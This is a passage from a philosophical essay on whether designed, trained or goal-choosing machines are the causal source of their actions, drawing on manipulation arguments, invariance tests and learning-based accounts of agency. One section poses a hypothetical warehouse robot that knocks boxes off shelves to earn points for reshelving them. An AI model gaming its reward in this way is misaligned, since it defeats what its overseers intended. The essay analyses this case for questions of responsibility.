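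According to Courtenage, designers displace machines as the source of their actions, because they choose the values and beliefs behind a machine's choices. People design companies too, but he thinks companies can still be the source of their actions because their human members bring their own ability to choose. He also makes an exception for *weak design*. If a design is abstract enough, its influence might fall below some threshold and leave the machine free enough to be responsible. An instruction to find useful work seems like a good candidate for weak design.

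The comparison fits Beth better than it fits a robot. The brainwashers hid what they did from her, but engineers could let a robot read its full specification, and its values would still be the ones they chose. So secrecy cannot be what matters. The remaining explanation is that somebody else determined the agent's values in enough detail, and to assess that we need a way to measure how much a designer determined.

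### A test for the causal source

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offered such a measure in 2017. They take the soft line about Ernie because they hold that Diana, not Ernie, is the causal source of the theft, and that nobody can be responsible for an action without being its causal source.

Deery and Nahmias begin with *interventionism*, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. By this standard, Diana's decision and Ernie's decision both cause the theft. To choose between them, they ask which decision has the steadier connection with the theft. Philosophers of science call this steadiness invariance. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* explains it as the extent to which a causal relationship would still hold as other things change, so it comes in degrees.

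Deery and Nahmias compare causes in two respects, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability:

- One cause is more *reliable* than another if, with the background conditions fixed, it predicts the effect over a wider range of changes to the cause itself.
- One cause is more *stable* than another if it predicts the effect over a wider range of changes to the background conditions.

The causal source of an action is the cause with the strongest overall connection to it, and several causes can tie. Once Ernie has decided to keep the wallet, rain will not stop him, but the sudden arrival of a police officer might. Diana has the power to ensure the theft, so she would have allowed for the officer, and her decision is a more stable cause than Ernie's. An ordinary thief in a deterministic universe has no designer like Diana. Events before his birth led to the theft only in combination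 with countless other details, so none of them is as stable a cause as his own decision.

### Two designers and twenty Tuesdays

Suppose that on a Tuesday morning an airport robot takes a passenger, Mrs Hall, to gate 12 in a wheelchair, and that the robot was built by one of two engineers, either Ruth or Joan. Ruth wants this particular trip to happen, so she programs her robot to make it, whatever else the airport needs that day, and stays at a screen in case anything goes wrong. Joan gives her robot only a second-order function, to find useful work, and does not mind what work it finds.

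To compare causes, we need a list of ways Tuesday could have gone. Suppose the airport could have been short of wheelchair attendants, baggage handlers, cleaners or desk staff. On its way to the gate, the robot could have met a clear corridor, a crowd, a wet floor, a broken lift or a locked door. That makes 4 × 5 = 20 possibilities. What actually happened is that the airport was short of wheelchair attendants and the corridor was clear.

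Once the robot has decided to take Mrs Hall, it can handle the clear corridor, the crowd and the wet floor on its own, but not the broken lift or the locked door. Ruth can get it past the broken lift by unlocking the goods lift, but she has no key to the locked door. Joan's robot takes up wheelchair work only if attendants are short. We count the days on which the robot would take Mrs Hall to the gate if someone made the decision in question, but not otherwise.

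| Decision | Staffing patterns | Conditions on the way | Days out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's, with no outside help | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Ruth's, if she stays at her screen | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Ruth's, if she goes home | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Joan's | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Reliability depends on how many different results each decision could have produced. If the airport has thirty gates, Ruth could have picked any of them and the robot would have gone there. The robot's own decision could also have been for any of the thirty, so the two decisions are equally reliable. Deery and Nahmias use stability to decide such cases. Ruth's decision is more stable, by 16 days to 12, so she is the causal source of the trip. Joan never picked a gate, so her robot's decision is more reliable than hers. It is also more stable, by 12 days to 3, so Joan's robot is the source of its own trip.

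If Ruth programs the robot and goes home, she only ties with it, because a designer who can reach a result only through a certain decision of the robot's succeeds only on days when that decision works. To beat the robot, she needs another way to get what she wants. She can correct the robot as it goes along, as Ruth does, or foresee the conditions and build a different robot to suit them, as Diana would.

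The totals depend on which days we list. If this airport were short of wheelchair attendants in all four staffing patterns, Joan's decision would lead to the trip on 12 days and tie with her robot's. This seems right if she knew about the shortage, because telling a robot to find useful work there would be a roundabout way of telling it to push wheelchairs.

### The boss, the assassin and the pothole

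Tierney and Glick object that the more reliable cause may not be the more stable one. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons an enemy's dinner on a Thursday evening. The assassin's decision is more reliable, because she could have chosen another method, day or hour, whereas the boss chose only whether to hire someone and whom to hire. But the boss's decision is more stable. A cold or a good film on television might have kept the assassin at home if she had been killing for fun, but not once the boss had hired her. If she had failed, he could have sent somebody else.

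Ruth's case goes the same way if we describe the trip in more detail. Suppose the robot can choose among three routes to each gate. Its decision now has 90 possible results and Ruth's has 30, so the robot is ahead on reliability while Ruth is ahead on stability. Deery and Nahmias give no rule for weighing one against the other. Tierney and Glick consider several ways to fill the gap:

- *A source has to win on both counts.* Then the murder has no source, and neither the boss nor the assassin can be responsible for it, which is hard to believe.
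- *Winning on either count is enough.* Then the boss and the assassin are both sources. But Ernie's decision is as reliable a cause of the theft as Diana's, so he is a source too, and he no longer differs from an ordinary thief.
- *Only stability counts.* Suppose a distracted driver crashes at a pothole, which would have led to a crash in a wider range of conditions than his distraction would. The pothole is then the source, although the driver is plainly to blame.
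- *Being a source comes in degrees.* Then Ernie is a source to the same degree as the ordinary thief, because how steadily his decision leads to the theft does not depend on Diana's.

The pothole example is a stronger objection to the claim about responsibility than to the claim about sources. The driver's action was driving without paying attention, which the pothole did not cause. The crash itself was an event rather than an action, so someone who wanted only to find the source of an *action* could accept that the pothole was the crash's steadiest cause.

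The assassin is a harder case. She planned the poisoning and stirred the poison into the dinner herself, so she moved herself as clearly as anyone does. Yet if only stability counts, the source of her action is the boss and not her. The boss's firmer control over the outcome is a good reason to blame him for the death, but it does not make her action his.

The result also depends on how we score the robot. Tierney and Glick say that we must ignore the manipulator's contribution when we assess a manipulated agent's decision, so the table leaves out Ruth's help. If we count her help as one of the robot's background conditions, the robot's decision also leads to the trip on 16 days. With the three routes included, the robot then ties on stability and wins on reliability, so it alone is the source. Tierney and Glick discuss a similar move in the assassin's case, where treating the boss's order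 as one of her reasons has the odd result that the boss drops out altogether. If the source can switch from Ruth to the robot because of how we classify Ruth's help, the test does not seem to track who did what.

Treating sourcehood as a matter of degree seems the best of these repairs, at least for actions. The robot's decision scores 12 whether Ruth or Joan built it, and Ruth's score of 16 does not lower that. The scores could instead be converted into shares that add up to one. The robot's share would then be 12/28, or about 43 per cent, if Ruth built it, and 12/15, or 80 per cent, if Joan did. Tierney and Glick reject this because two people who do something together may each be fully responsible for it, and because adding any cause, however slight, would reduce everyone else's share.

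They think the test is instead useful for finding where to step in to change what happens. Anyone who wanted to stop Mrs Hall's trip would do best to persuade Ruth, because she would get round most other obstacles. With Joan's robot, it would be better to change the robot's decision.

### The earliest source of control

Usher independently developed a similar theory. It relies on what he calls *teleological control*, the ability to reach the same end by different paths, as a cheetah does when it turns with the gazelle it is chasing. He illustrates this with a computer simulation in which a predator always heads for its prey's current position. The prey turned at random in twenty runs, and the predator reached it every time.

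Usher calls a cause *robust* to the extent that its effect would still follow in similar situations. One way to measure this is by the proportion of those situations in which it does. He holds that an agent is responsible for an effect if she is the *earliest* source of robust control over it. If someone else controls her goals, her degree of responsibility depends on the difference between her own control and that person's control over her. Usher gives no formula, but subtracting the scores in the table suggests what his account implies. Ruth's score of 16 is higher than the robot's 12, so the robot has no responsibility. Joan was not steering her robot towards wheelchairs and would have let it clean floors, so nothing is subtracted from its score of 12.

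Teleological control is not enough for responsibility in Usher's theory. A responsible agent must also be able to reason about what to do, and the action must serve things she cares about in the long run. Someone with paranoid schizophrenia who commits murder because voices have told her to save the world may act with great control, but Usher does not hold her responsible. Joan's robot could therefore be the earliest robust cause of the trip without being responsible for it.

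Usher takes the hard line about Ernie. He argues that Diana predicted the actual course of events, so if it had rained on the day of the theft, she could have done nothing to ensure that the theft still happened. Tierney and Glick reply that if it had been going to rain, she would have carried out her plan somewhat differently. Each side seems to be right about a different decision of Diana's. Her decision *to have the wallet stolen* would lead to a theft in any weather, because she would build whatever zygote the weather required, but her decision *to arrange these atoms in this way* might not lead to one if it rained even briefly. In any case, nobody who builds robots is in her position. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that even if determinism is true, perfect prediction is impossible in a universe with laws like ours.

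Usher allows that his verdict might change if Diana used programming instead of prediction, because programming can shape someone's values in a way that survives changes in the circumstances. The warehouse engineers did not know which boxes would fall and did not need to, because they built a robot that picks up fallen boxes wherever they are. So although Usher thinks Ernie is responsible, he could still say that a robot's behaviour traces back to the people who programmed it.

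The word "earliest" matters most when Ruth programs the robot and goes home, because she and the robot then tie at 12 days each. Deery and Nahmias would call them both sources, but Usher's theory favours Ruth because she came first. That seems unfair to the robot, whose skill is why her plan works on so many days. If she made it better at finding its way through crowds, her decision would lead to the trip more robustly, so the theory would trace the trip to her more firmly. By the same reasoning, a clumsy collie would have a better claim than a champion to be the source of its herding, since the shepherd's whistle gets the sheep into the pen more reliably when the dog is skilled.

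### How a designed agent could be responsible

McKenna's hard-line reply does not need a difference between Ernie and the rest of us. He starts from Case 4 of Pereboom's series, where Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe, and it is far from obvious that such a man is not responsible. If no step in the series makes a difference, it is not obvious that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1 either. Tierney and Glick call this kind of reply more principled and stable, but also more counterintuitive, because it means blaming someone whose reasoning neuroscientists have influenced all his life.

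The hard line is easier to take about sources than about responsibility. In Usher's version of Case 1, the neuroscientists only increase the weight that Plum gives to selfish reasons. Plum still notices Ms White, considers what he would gain and decides what to do. One could refuse to blame him and still hold that he killed her. One could not say the same of Wolf's android, because its operator does the noticing, considering and deciding.

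Some defenders of manipulation arguments replace the manipulator with a force field or a machine that came into existence by chance. Deery and Nahmias then switch to the hard line, because nothing outside the agent has a steadier connection with the act than the agent does. Many people may still feel that Plum is not responsible. If so, the feeling was never evidence that someone else was the source of what he did, because the new version has no manipulator.

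Gudmunsen was doubtful about designed agents in his 2023 thesis, but in a 2025 paper he argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that they can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. He finds that each of the main replies to design cases allows for designing a responsible agent, though some restrict the designer much more than others.

These views would restrict the designer differently. On the hard-line view, she may do as she likes, provided that the agent ends up with the right capacities. A follower of Mele would have to forbid her to install values that the agent can never shed, which may be very hard to avoid in something that needs a goal before it can start learning. On Deery and Nahmias's test, she must not have more control over the agent's particular acts than the agent has. Joan already meets that condition, and Ruth could meet it by leaving.

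### Specifying an act and correcting it

Suppose a woman who had no part in building the robot hires it for the day. She tells it to take Mrs Hall to gate 12 and sits at Ruth's screen with the key to the goods lift. Her decision leads to the trip on 16 days, as Ruth's did, whereas Joan scored 3 even though she designed a whole robot. So how much someone specified, and whether she would have corrected the robot if it had strayed, may matter more than whether the robot had a designer. The tracing argument's fourth premise covers only who chose the things in the agent that determine what it does, and does not mention correction.

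What someone specified depends on how we describe the act. Joan's robot would have found some useful work on each of the twenty days, so Joan has a strong claim to be a source of its working at all, but hardly any claim to be a source of its trip to gate 12. This supports the idea that someone who gives an agent a second-order function is the source of that function but not of the particular job. It also means that a designer's claim can weaken gradually as the description of the act becomes more specific.

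Correction raises a further difficulty. The lift was working on the actual Tuesday, so after programming the robot, Ruth watched it go and did nothing. Yet her readiness to help puts her ahead of the robot, when the two would otherwise tie. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a man named Black secretly monitors Jones and will make him choose a certain action if he shows any sign of choosing another. Jones chooses that action by himself, so Black never interferes. Most people think Jones is responsible, because Black played no part in what happened.

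Unlike Black, Ruth gave the agent its goal. But her unused key to the goods lift contributed no more to the trip than Black did to Jones's choice, and it would be strange if that key made the trip hers and not the robot's. Her readiness to use it shows how determined she was to get this result, which is a good reason to hold her answerable for it. To displace the robot as the source of the trip, she would have to use her controls a lot. If she only unlocked the lift once, the robot would still have done most of the steering. But if she chose every turn and told it when to stop for each passer-by, she would be doing what Wolf's operator does, and it would not matter whether she had built the robot or hired it.

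## Does it matter that a system was trained and not programmed?

The tracing argument's second premise is that the designer chose the agent's implementation. This fits a robot whose engineers wrote its controller line by line. It fits less well if the controller is a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The engineers don't pick these values one by one. They choose an objective that scores the network's performance, some data or a simulated world for it to practise on, and a learning procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the score. The final parameters largely determine what the robot does, and the engineers may not know what any one of them is for.

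The engineers still decide what the robot can sense, which movements it can make, how big the network is, when training stops and which trained network to install. Most importantly, they choose the objective, which normally expresses what they want the robot for. So training gives us reason to doubt the premise about implementation, but little reason to doubt the premise about the robot's overall function.

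### A defender that learns which way to move

*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) separates the designers' contribution from the system's in a model small enough to work through by hand. In this "invasion game", an attacker shows an arrow, then moves one step left or right. A defender has to make the same move to block the attacker. The designers give the defender two arrows to perceive, two possible moves, a connection from each arrow to each move, and a learning rule, but they don't tell it what the arrows mean.

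Every connection starts with a weight of 1. When the defender sees an arrow, its chance of making a certain move is the weight of the connection from that arrow to that move, divided by the total weight of all the connections from that arrow, so it starts at 50 per cent. In the simplest version of the rule, each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the connection that produced it. After *k* successes with the right arrow, the defender's chance of moving right when it next sees that arrow is therefore (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*), which is 67 per cent after one success, 90 per cent after eight and 99 per cent after ninety-eight.

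Räz does not count the defender's first moves as actions, because the designers and a random number generator account for them completely. He thinks the later odds are "up to the model", because they are not random and the designers did not set them. The model acquired them by dealing with the attacker. A defender whose designers hard-wired the correct responses blocks perfectly from the first round, but he does not regard it as even a rudimentary agent.

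In another version of the game, the attacker starts pointing the wrong way after 250 rounds. The hard-wired defender would then fail every time, while the one that learns can recover. It recovers faster if it gradually forgets what it has learned, though forgetting lowers the best success rate it can reach. The designers choose how much it forgets.

Räz admits that the defender is too simple to be a full agent. The designers chose its connections and learning rule, and can predict what it will learn. He thinks a more flexible structure and learning rule would give such a system more control. But he also requires learning for all agency, and accepts that newborn babies are not agents. This seems too strict if agency only means self-movement, since a newly hatched cuckoo moves itself when it pushes eggs out of the nest.

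### How training can give a system functions and goals

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) extends the selected-effect account of function from natural selection to training. A learning procedure keeps combinations of weights with the right effects and changes those with the wrong effects. A feature of the trained network can therefore have the function of doing whatever led the procedure to keep it, even if no engineer knows the feature exists.

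Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A gas leak may persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend the hose, but poisoning people is not its function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions because both produce complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

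Butlin then asks whether such a system meets Dretske's condition that an inner state must come to control behaviour through learning, partly because of what it indicates. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigns each category a probability for a given picture, and the learning procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet occurs mainly when the picture shows a panda, and this pattern makes it answer "panda". Training kept the weights that connect this pattern to the answer partly because the pattern occurred with pandas, so Butlin concludes that AlexNet meets the condition.

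This seems right about the wiring. Dretske's electrician had to know what the thermostat's metal strip indicated, whereas nobody needed to know which pattern in AlexNet indicated pandas. But people did supply AlexNet's labels, while Dretske's bird didn't need to be told that the butterfly had made it sick. Dretske's position is also unclear. Butlin notes that he declared artificial intelligence impossible in 1993, arguing that nothing artificial is a product of learning, even though his 1988 book mentions learning in networks.

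Butlin thinks AlexNet shows that Dretske's test is too easy. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, much as a heart has the function of pumping, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, what a system does affects the situation it faces next. After each action it receives a reward, which is just a number, and it learns to collect as much reward as it can over a whole series of actions. One method, Q-learning, estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, written Q(*s*, *a*). After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

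R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a baggage robot gets 10 points for carrying a case through a door and none for opening the door. All its estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and for simplicity it corrects each estimate by the full error. After its first delivery, its estimate for carrying a case through rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 9. It now tends to open the door because that leads to carrying a case through, even though opening the door has never earned it a point.

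Butlin thinks this is what makes a system an agent. On his view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to their *instrumental value*, meaning what they contribute to later results. He says such a system has a goal as well as functions, and that the goal belongs to the whole system because only the whole system interacts with its surroundings over a series of actions. This could give McAdam an overall function that comes from the robot's own training rather than its makers' brief.

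However, the engineers wrote the reward, and Butlin says that every actual form of learning comes from either natural selection or design and has a function of its own. On Millikan's theory, the robot's goal would then be a derived function that comes from the engineers' purposes, while on Garson and Papineau's it could come directly from the robot's history. Butlin makes a good case that training can give a whole system a goal, but this doesn't make the goal independent of whoever set up the training.

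His account also makes agency depend heavily on the past. Engineers often stop training a system and use it in a fixed form, and Butlin says that it is still an agent because learning explains what it does. If they train a second network to copy the first one's responses, by showing it the correct response to each situation, the copy may behave exactly like the first. But Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training took no account of what the responses led to. For the same reason, he denies agency to language models that have only learned to predict the next word, although he allows that a chatbot built on one could become an agent if it chose replies for their effects on the conversation.

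The copy makes it difficult to use Butlin's account to settle who moves the robot, because both controllers would steer by the sensors and get the same cases to the same planes. McAdam could say that both robots move themselves, since each controller has the function of producing behaviour that serves the whole. Butlin's distinction seems better suited to deciding whether a robot pursues a goal that it acquired by learning.

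### Agency by degrees

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and says that some of these systems act for reasons. They use a model of their surroundings to predict what different actions would lead to, compare the results and choose accordingly. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that this is only a more sophisticated way of pursuing goals. He thinks acting for reasons also requires beliefs that the system owns, and that people come to own theirs partly by being able to reflect on their reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether there is a less demanding way to own beliefs.

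Dung rates systems on five dimensions rather than drawing a single line between agents and everything else. The dimensions are how far a system pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it affects the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A program that learns to play video games may plan quite well but affect only a virtual world. The baggage robot moves real suitcases but may be no better at reflecting on why it does so.

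Autonomy matters most for the tracing argument. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without prompting, as animals can. It is highly autonomous if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what it started with. Dung includes learning because a designer still largely controls the behaviour of a system whose dispositions are mostly innate.

That is often true of machines, but how much a system has learned is an unreliable measure of how much its designer controls. The cuckoo chick's behaviour is innate, and no designer controls it. Conversely, a trainer can arrange the lessons so carefully that the system does exactly what she planned, which Turing considered cheating. A robot that learned everything from her might be less independent than one whose programmer gave it a few general rules and left.

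### Systems that choose their own goals

Some researchers try to let the system choose its goals too. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that generate their own goals and learn to achieve them. It calls these agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". It defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as a position on the floor, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary reinforcement learning with several goals, engineers supply both parts. An autotelic agent has to represent goals, pick among them and measure its own progress.

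This is less of a break than it sounds. Colas and his co-authors say in their survey that researchers can often make a system with external goals autotelic by building the goal-generating process into the agent. Suppose engineers run a program in their office that picks practice targets for a robot, and then copy it onto the robot's own computer. The robot now generates its own goals, but using the same rule as before.

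Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a goal-choosing agent from a language model and left it to run in the folder that contained its own code. The work divides up roughly as follows:

- *What the designers fixed.* They chose the language model, Qwen3-4B, and a loop in which it plans, runs code and looks at the result. They gave it tools to list, read and write files, instructed it to be curious, and added a step at which it has to propose a task if no user has given it one.
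- *What it learned.* The model came with habits from its earlier training, and the researchers did not train it further. Between runs it kept only what it had written in a memory file.
- *What it chose.* It decided which tasks to attempt and what to write down. Left alone for several runs, it produced eight kinds of program: a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and checkers for leap years, primes, palindromes, perfect numbers and square numbers.

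Nachkov and colleagues describe the agent's behavior but do not measure success rates. They say the agent solved its self-chosen tasks very well but chose them badly. It sometimes failed to record a finished task and set itself the same one again. It explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same files repeatedly. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied on the next run but did not save the request, so the effect soon wore off. The researchers attribute its choice of programs to how common such exercises are in the model's training data.

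Nobody told this agent to write a palindrome checker, so its designers have only a weak claim to be the source of that choice. The agent's claim is also weak, because it had no apparent reason to prefer palindromes to anything else and did not build on its choice afterwards. It is more like the airport robot that drew its job in a weighted lottery than the one that revised its criterion through experience.

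Two papers find a similar limit in other systems. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) says that autotelic and curiosity-driven methods can produce varied behaviour without a fixed task, but that an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, still defines what counts as improvement. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) says that systems working on open scientific problems generate real sub-goals, such as which candidate to inspect next, but do not yet formulate the problems themselves, for instance by proposing their own measure of success. Popa's description of machine goals as sub-goals of human ones therefore still fits these systems fairly well.

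### Where the agent ends and its makers begin

Engineers also need to know which systems are agents, because a system that pursues goals can be dangerous in ways that other machines are not. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a definition that an experimenter could test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A system's *policy* is the rule that connects what it perceives with what it does.

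They illustrate it with a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse tries to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10 per cent chance that it is on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can change either the ice or the cheese and give the mouse time to learn about the change.

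| Ends up on its chosen side | Cheese is on the right | Success heading right | Success heading left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |

A real mouse would start heading left in the last two cases, so it counts as an agent. A clockwork mouse that always heads right does equally well in the first case but would not adapt to the others. We can also test what the real mouse is after by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. It would then stop adjusting to the ice, which suggests that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

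Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so on its own it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have made a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts, and counts as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

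This seems to support the tracing argument, but a trained system has more than one possible boundary. Imagine that a firm trains a heating controller in a simulated house, rewarding it for keeping the rooms at 20 degrees, and then fixes its policy. If the heater starts to cool the rooms, the fixed controller will not adapt. The controller and its training program together will adapt if someone runs the program again with the changed heater. Training then adapts the means, so the engineers do not have to work out the new policy. But they still have to adapt the end. If the residents decide that they prefer 16 degrees, the training program will go on rewarding 20 until an engineer changes the reward.

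The boundary also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model omits a real decision but includes something that directly depends on it, their method will label that thing as the decision. Suppose we include only the thermostat, the heater and the room. We alter the heater and wait a year, during which the makers replace the thermostat with a new version. The thermostat would then seem to have adapted by itself, although its makers adapted it.

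One can avoid this question by ignoring where a system came from. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a criterion that depends only on whether we can consistently interpret a machine's inner states as beliefs about a decision problem it is solving. The drawback is that we can interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing its surroundings.

Kenton and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Butlin about a system whose training has stopped, because they ask what it would do if things changed, while he asks why it does what it does. Neither conclusion settles whose behaviour it is. A cuckoo chick would keep pushing eggs out of the nest even if this stopped helping cuckoos, and only its lineage would adapt, over many generations. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the lineage is therefore a better candidate for an agent than the chick, even though the chick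 pushes out the eggs.

### Unforeseen behaviour

Suppose the engineers train a new warehouse robot by giving it a point for every fallen box it puts back on a shelf. It learns to nudge boxes off the shelves when the aisles are clear so that it can pick them up again. The engineers did not plan this and would have prevented it if they had thought of it. They chose the objective that led to the nudging and may well be answerable for the damage, but they have a much weaker claim to be the source of the nudging than if they had programmed it.

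The fact that the engineers didn't foresee the nudging doesn't make it the robot's own. Ordinary programming errors are unforeseen too, and if a misplaced minus sign makes a robot spin on the spot, nobody thinks the robot set out to spin. Training can produce equally pointless quirks. The robot might swerve whenever it sees yellow tape because there happened to be tape near the corners in its practice sessions. The nudging and the swerving both surprised the engineers, but the nudging has a better claim to be the robot's own, since the robot learned to nudge boxes because of what nudging leads to.

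The designers of Räz's defender can predict that it will learn to move right when it sees the right arrow, but it still learns this from its own successes. Likewise, a parent may know that a child who touches a hot stove will keep away from it afterwards, but the child's caution is still her own. So whether a behaviour is the system's own does not depend on whether anyone foresaw it.

Even the nudging is only partly the robot's own. The robot discovered that nudging earns points, but the engineers decided that it would pursue points, and its training gives it no way to evaluate whether they are worth pursuing. The engineers' claim to the nudging can also become stronger later. If they notice it in tests and install the robot anyway, because the number of boxes it shelves is good for marketing, they have chosen that behaviour as well. Their noticing doesn't change the robot, so its own claim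 to the nudging need not weaken when theirs becomes stronger.

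## How people judge designed and manipulated agents

Many people feel that an act belongs less to an agent when somebody else has planned what the agent will do. The arguments about Diana's zygote and Professor Plum start from this reaction. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tried to find out which details of such stories produce it. They mostly ask about blame and free will, so their results are only indirect evidence about the causal source of an action.

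### Bill and Dr Z

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) gave 240 people recruited online a story about Bill, who hates Mrs White, thinks calmly about what to do and kills her. Half of them read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and arranged his upbringing so that he would want to kill her. The others read that a family adopted Bill before Dr Z could start, and that Bill came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the second group, 91 per cent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent in the first.

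The readers may have thought Bill lacked ultimate control over his values, or they may have imagined that the upbringing had damaged his mind. To test the second explanation, Sripada also asked whether Bill acted on false or missing information, and whether the killing conflicted with who he was deep down. In his statistical model, the answers to these questions accounted for 82 per cent of the difference in judgements of free will, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

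He then gave 120 new participants the manipulation story with an extra paragraph, in which Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, and had values and hopes like anyone else. This time 66 per cent said Bill acted of his own free will. Average agreement with the statements about poor information fell from 63 per cent in the first study to 30 per cent, but agreement with the statements about Bill's deeper self fell only from 38 to 32 per cent.

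The statements about Bill's deeper self measure more than damage to his mind. Two of the three mention Dr Z, and one of these includes the claim that Bill killed *only because Dr Z wanted him to*. Someone who agrees with that may simply think that Dr Z is the source of the killing, as a defender of the tracing argument would. However, some of the statements that did not mention Dr Z also helped to explain the difference, so this view of Dr Z cannot fully account for it.

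People who already thought Bill was unfree may also have looked for something wrong with him to justify their view. Bjornsson, in *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, mentions critics who faulted Sripada's use of similar statistical models in related work. The extra paragraph is better evidence because it changed the story itself, but it changed several things at once. For example, it also said that Bill was not a robot who simply did as others instructed. And Sripada compared its readers with those in the earlier study instead of randomly assigning people to the two versions.

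Dr Z chose the act and shaped Bill from infancy to perform it, yet about two-thirds of these readers thought that Bill acted freely. This gives little support to the tracing argument's fourth premise, though the share was well below the 91 per cent who thought that the unmanipulated Bill acted freely.

Bill is more like Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, than like a new robot, because readers can imagine a real Bill underneath who would never have killed anyone. Sripada believes that agents don't seem unfree when someone creates them whole, as in Mele's zygote case, but he gives no data on such cases in this paper.

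### When the plan succeeds

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw tested whether a manipulator's intention matters when the manipulated agent's situation is the same either way. They had 78 people read about a government that causes a food shortage by destroying farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal food and kill people. In one version the government causes the shortage on purpose, to get the workers to start a war, and in the other it does so by accident. Nothing in the story suggested that the workers knew about any plan. Readers blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack. Their average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35 in that version and 5.32 in the accidental one.

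In another study, with 334 readers, both versions of the story had the government planning for the workers to attack a village called Shaki. The workers attacked Shaki in one version and Nobi, a village on the other side of the country, in the second. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they attacked Shaki and 4.27 when they attacked Nobi. Blame for the government was almost the same, at 6.05 and 6.01. So the readers did not seem to be dividing a fixed amount of blame between the workers and the government.

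Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether it matters that someone intended the very act the agent performed. But the versions differed in other ways too, since readers who were told that the workers attacked Nobi also learned that the government had not foreseen the attack and was dismayed by it. The difference in blame was also small. If the true difference is that size, a study with 334 people would detect it only about half the time, so the experiment needs repeating with a larger sample.

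Phillips and Shaw used four different stories with 300 people to check whether readers might have assumed that a planned shortage was harder to resist than an accidental one. Participants again blamed the manipulated agents less when the manipulator had planned the act (4.20 compared with 5.15). Half of the participants rated whether the manipulator *made* the agents do it, and agreed much more when there was a plan (5.27 compared with 3.51). The other half rated whether the *situation* caused the act, and the plan made no significant difference. Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see the planner as controlling the agent from a distance. If they are right, the idea behind the tracing argument comes naturally to people even when the planner never deals with the agent directly.

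### Which features of a manipulator matter

A manipulator is usually a person who acts on purpose, foresees the result, and wants it. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) separated these features in seven experiments, each with 480 people in the United States.

In one of Murray and Lombrozo's six stories, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and another man falls backwards, hits his head and dies. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far the tourist and the businessman each caused the death, exercised free will, were morally responsible and deserved blame. Murray and Lombrozo averaged these four ratings into one score for each character.

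The businessman's score did not change significantly when a tourist rather than a pigeon dropped the object, when the tourist dropped it on purpose, or when the tourist foresaw what the businessman would do. Three other features lowered the score. The table gives the average scores across all six stories for the versions in which the person in the businessman's position meant to kill.

| What the manipulator does | Score without this feature | Score with this feature |
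|---|---|---|
| Intends the other person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also bypasses the other person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

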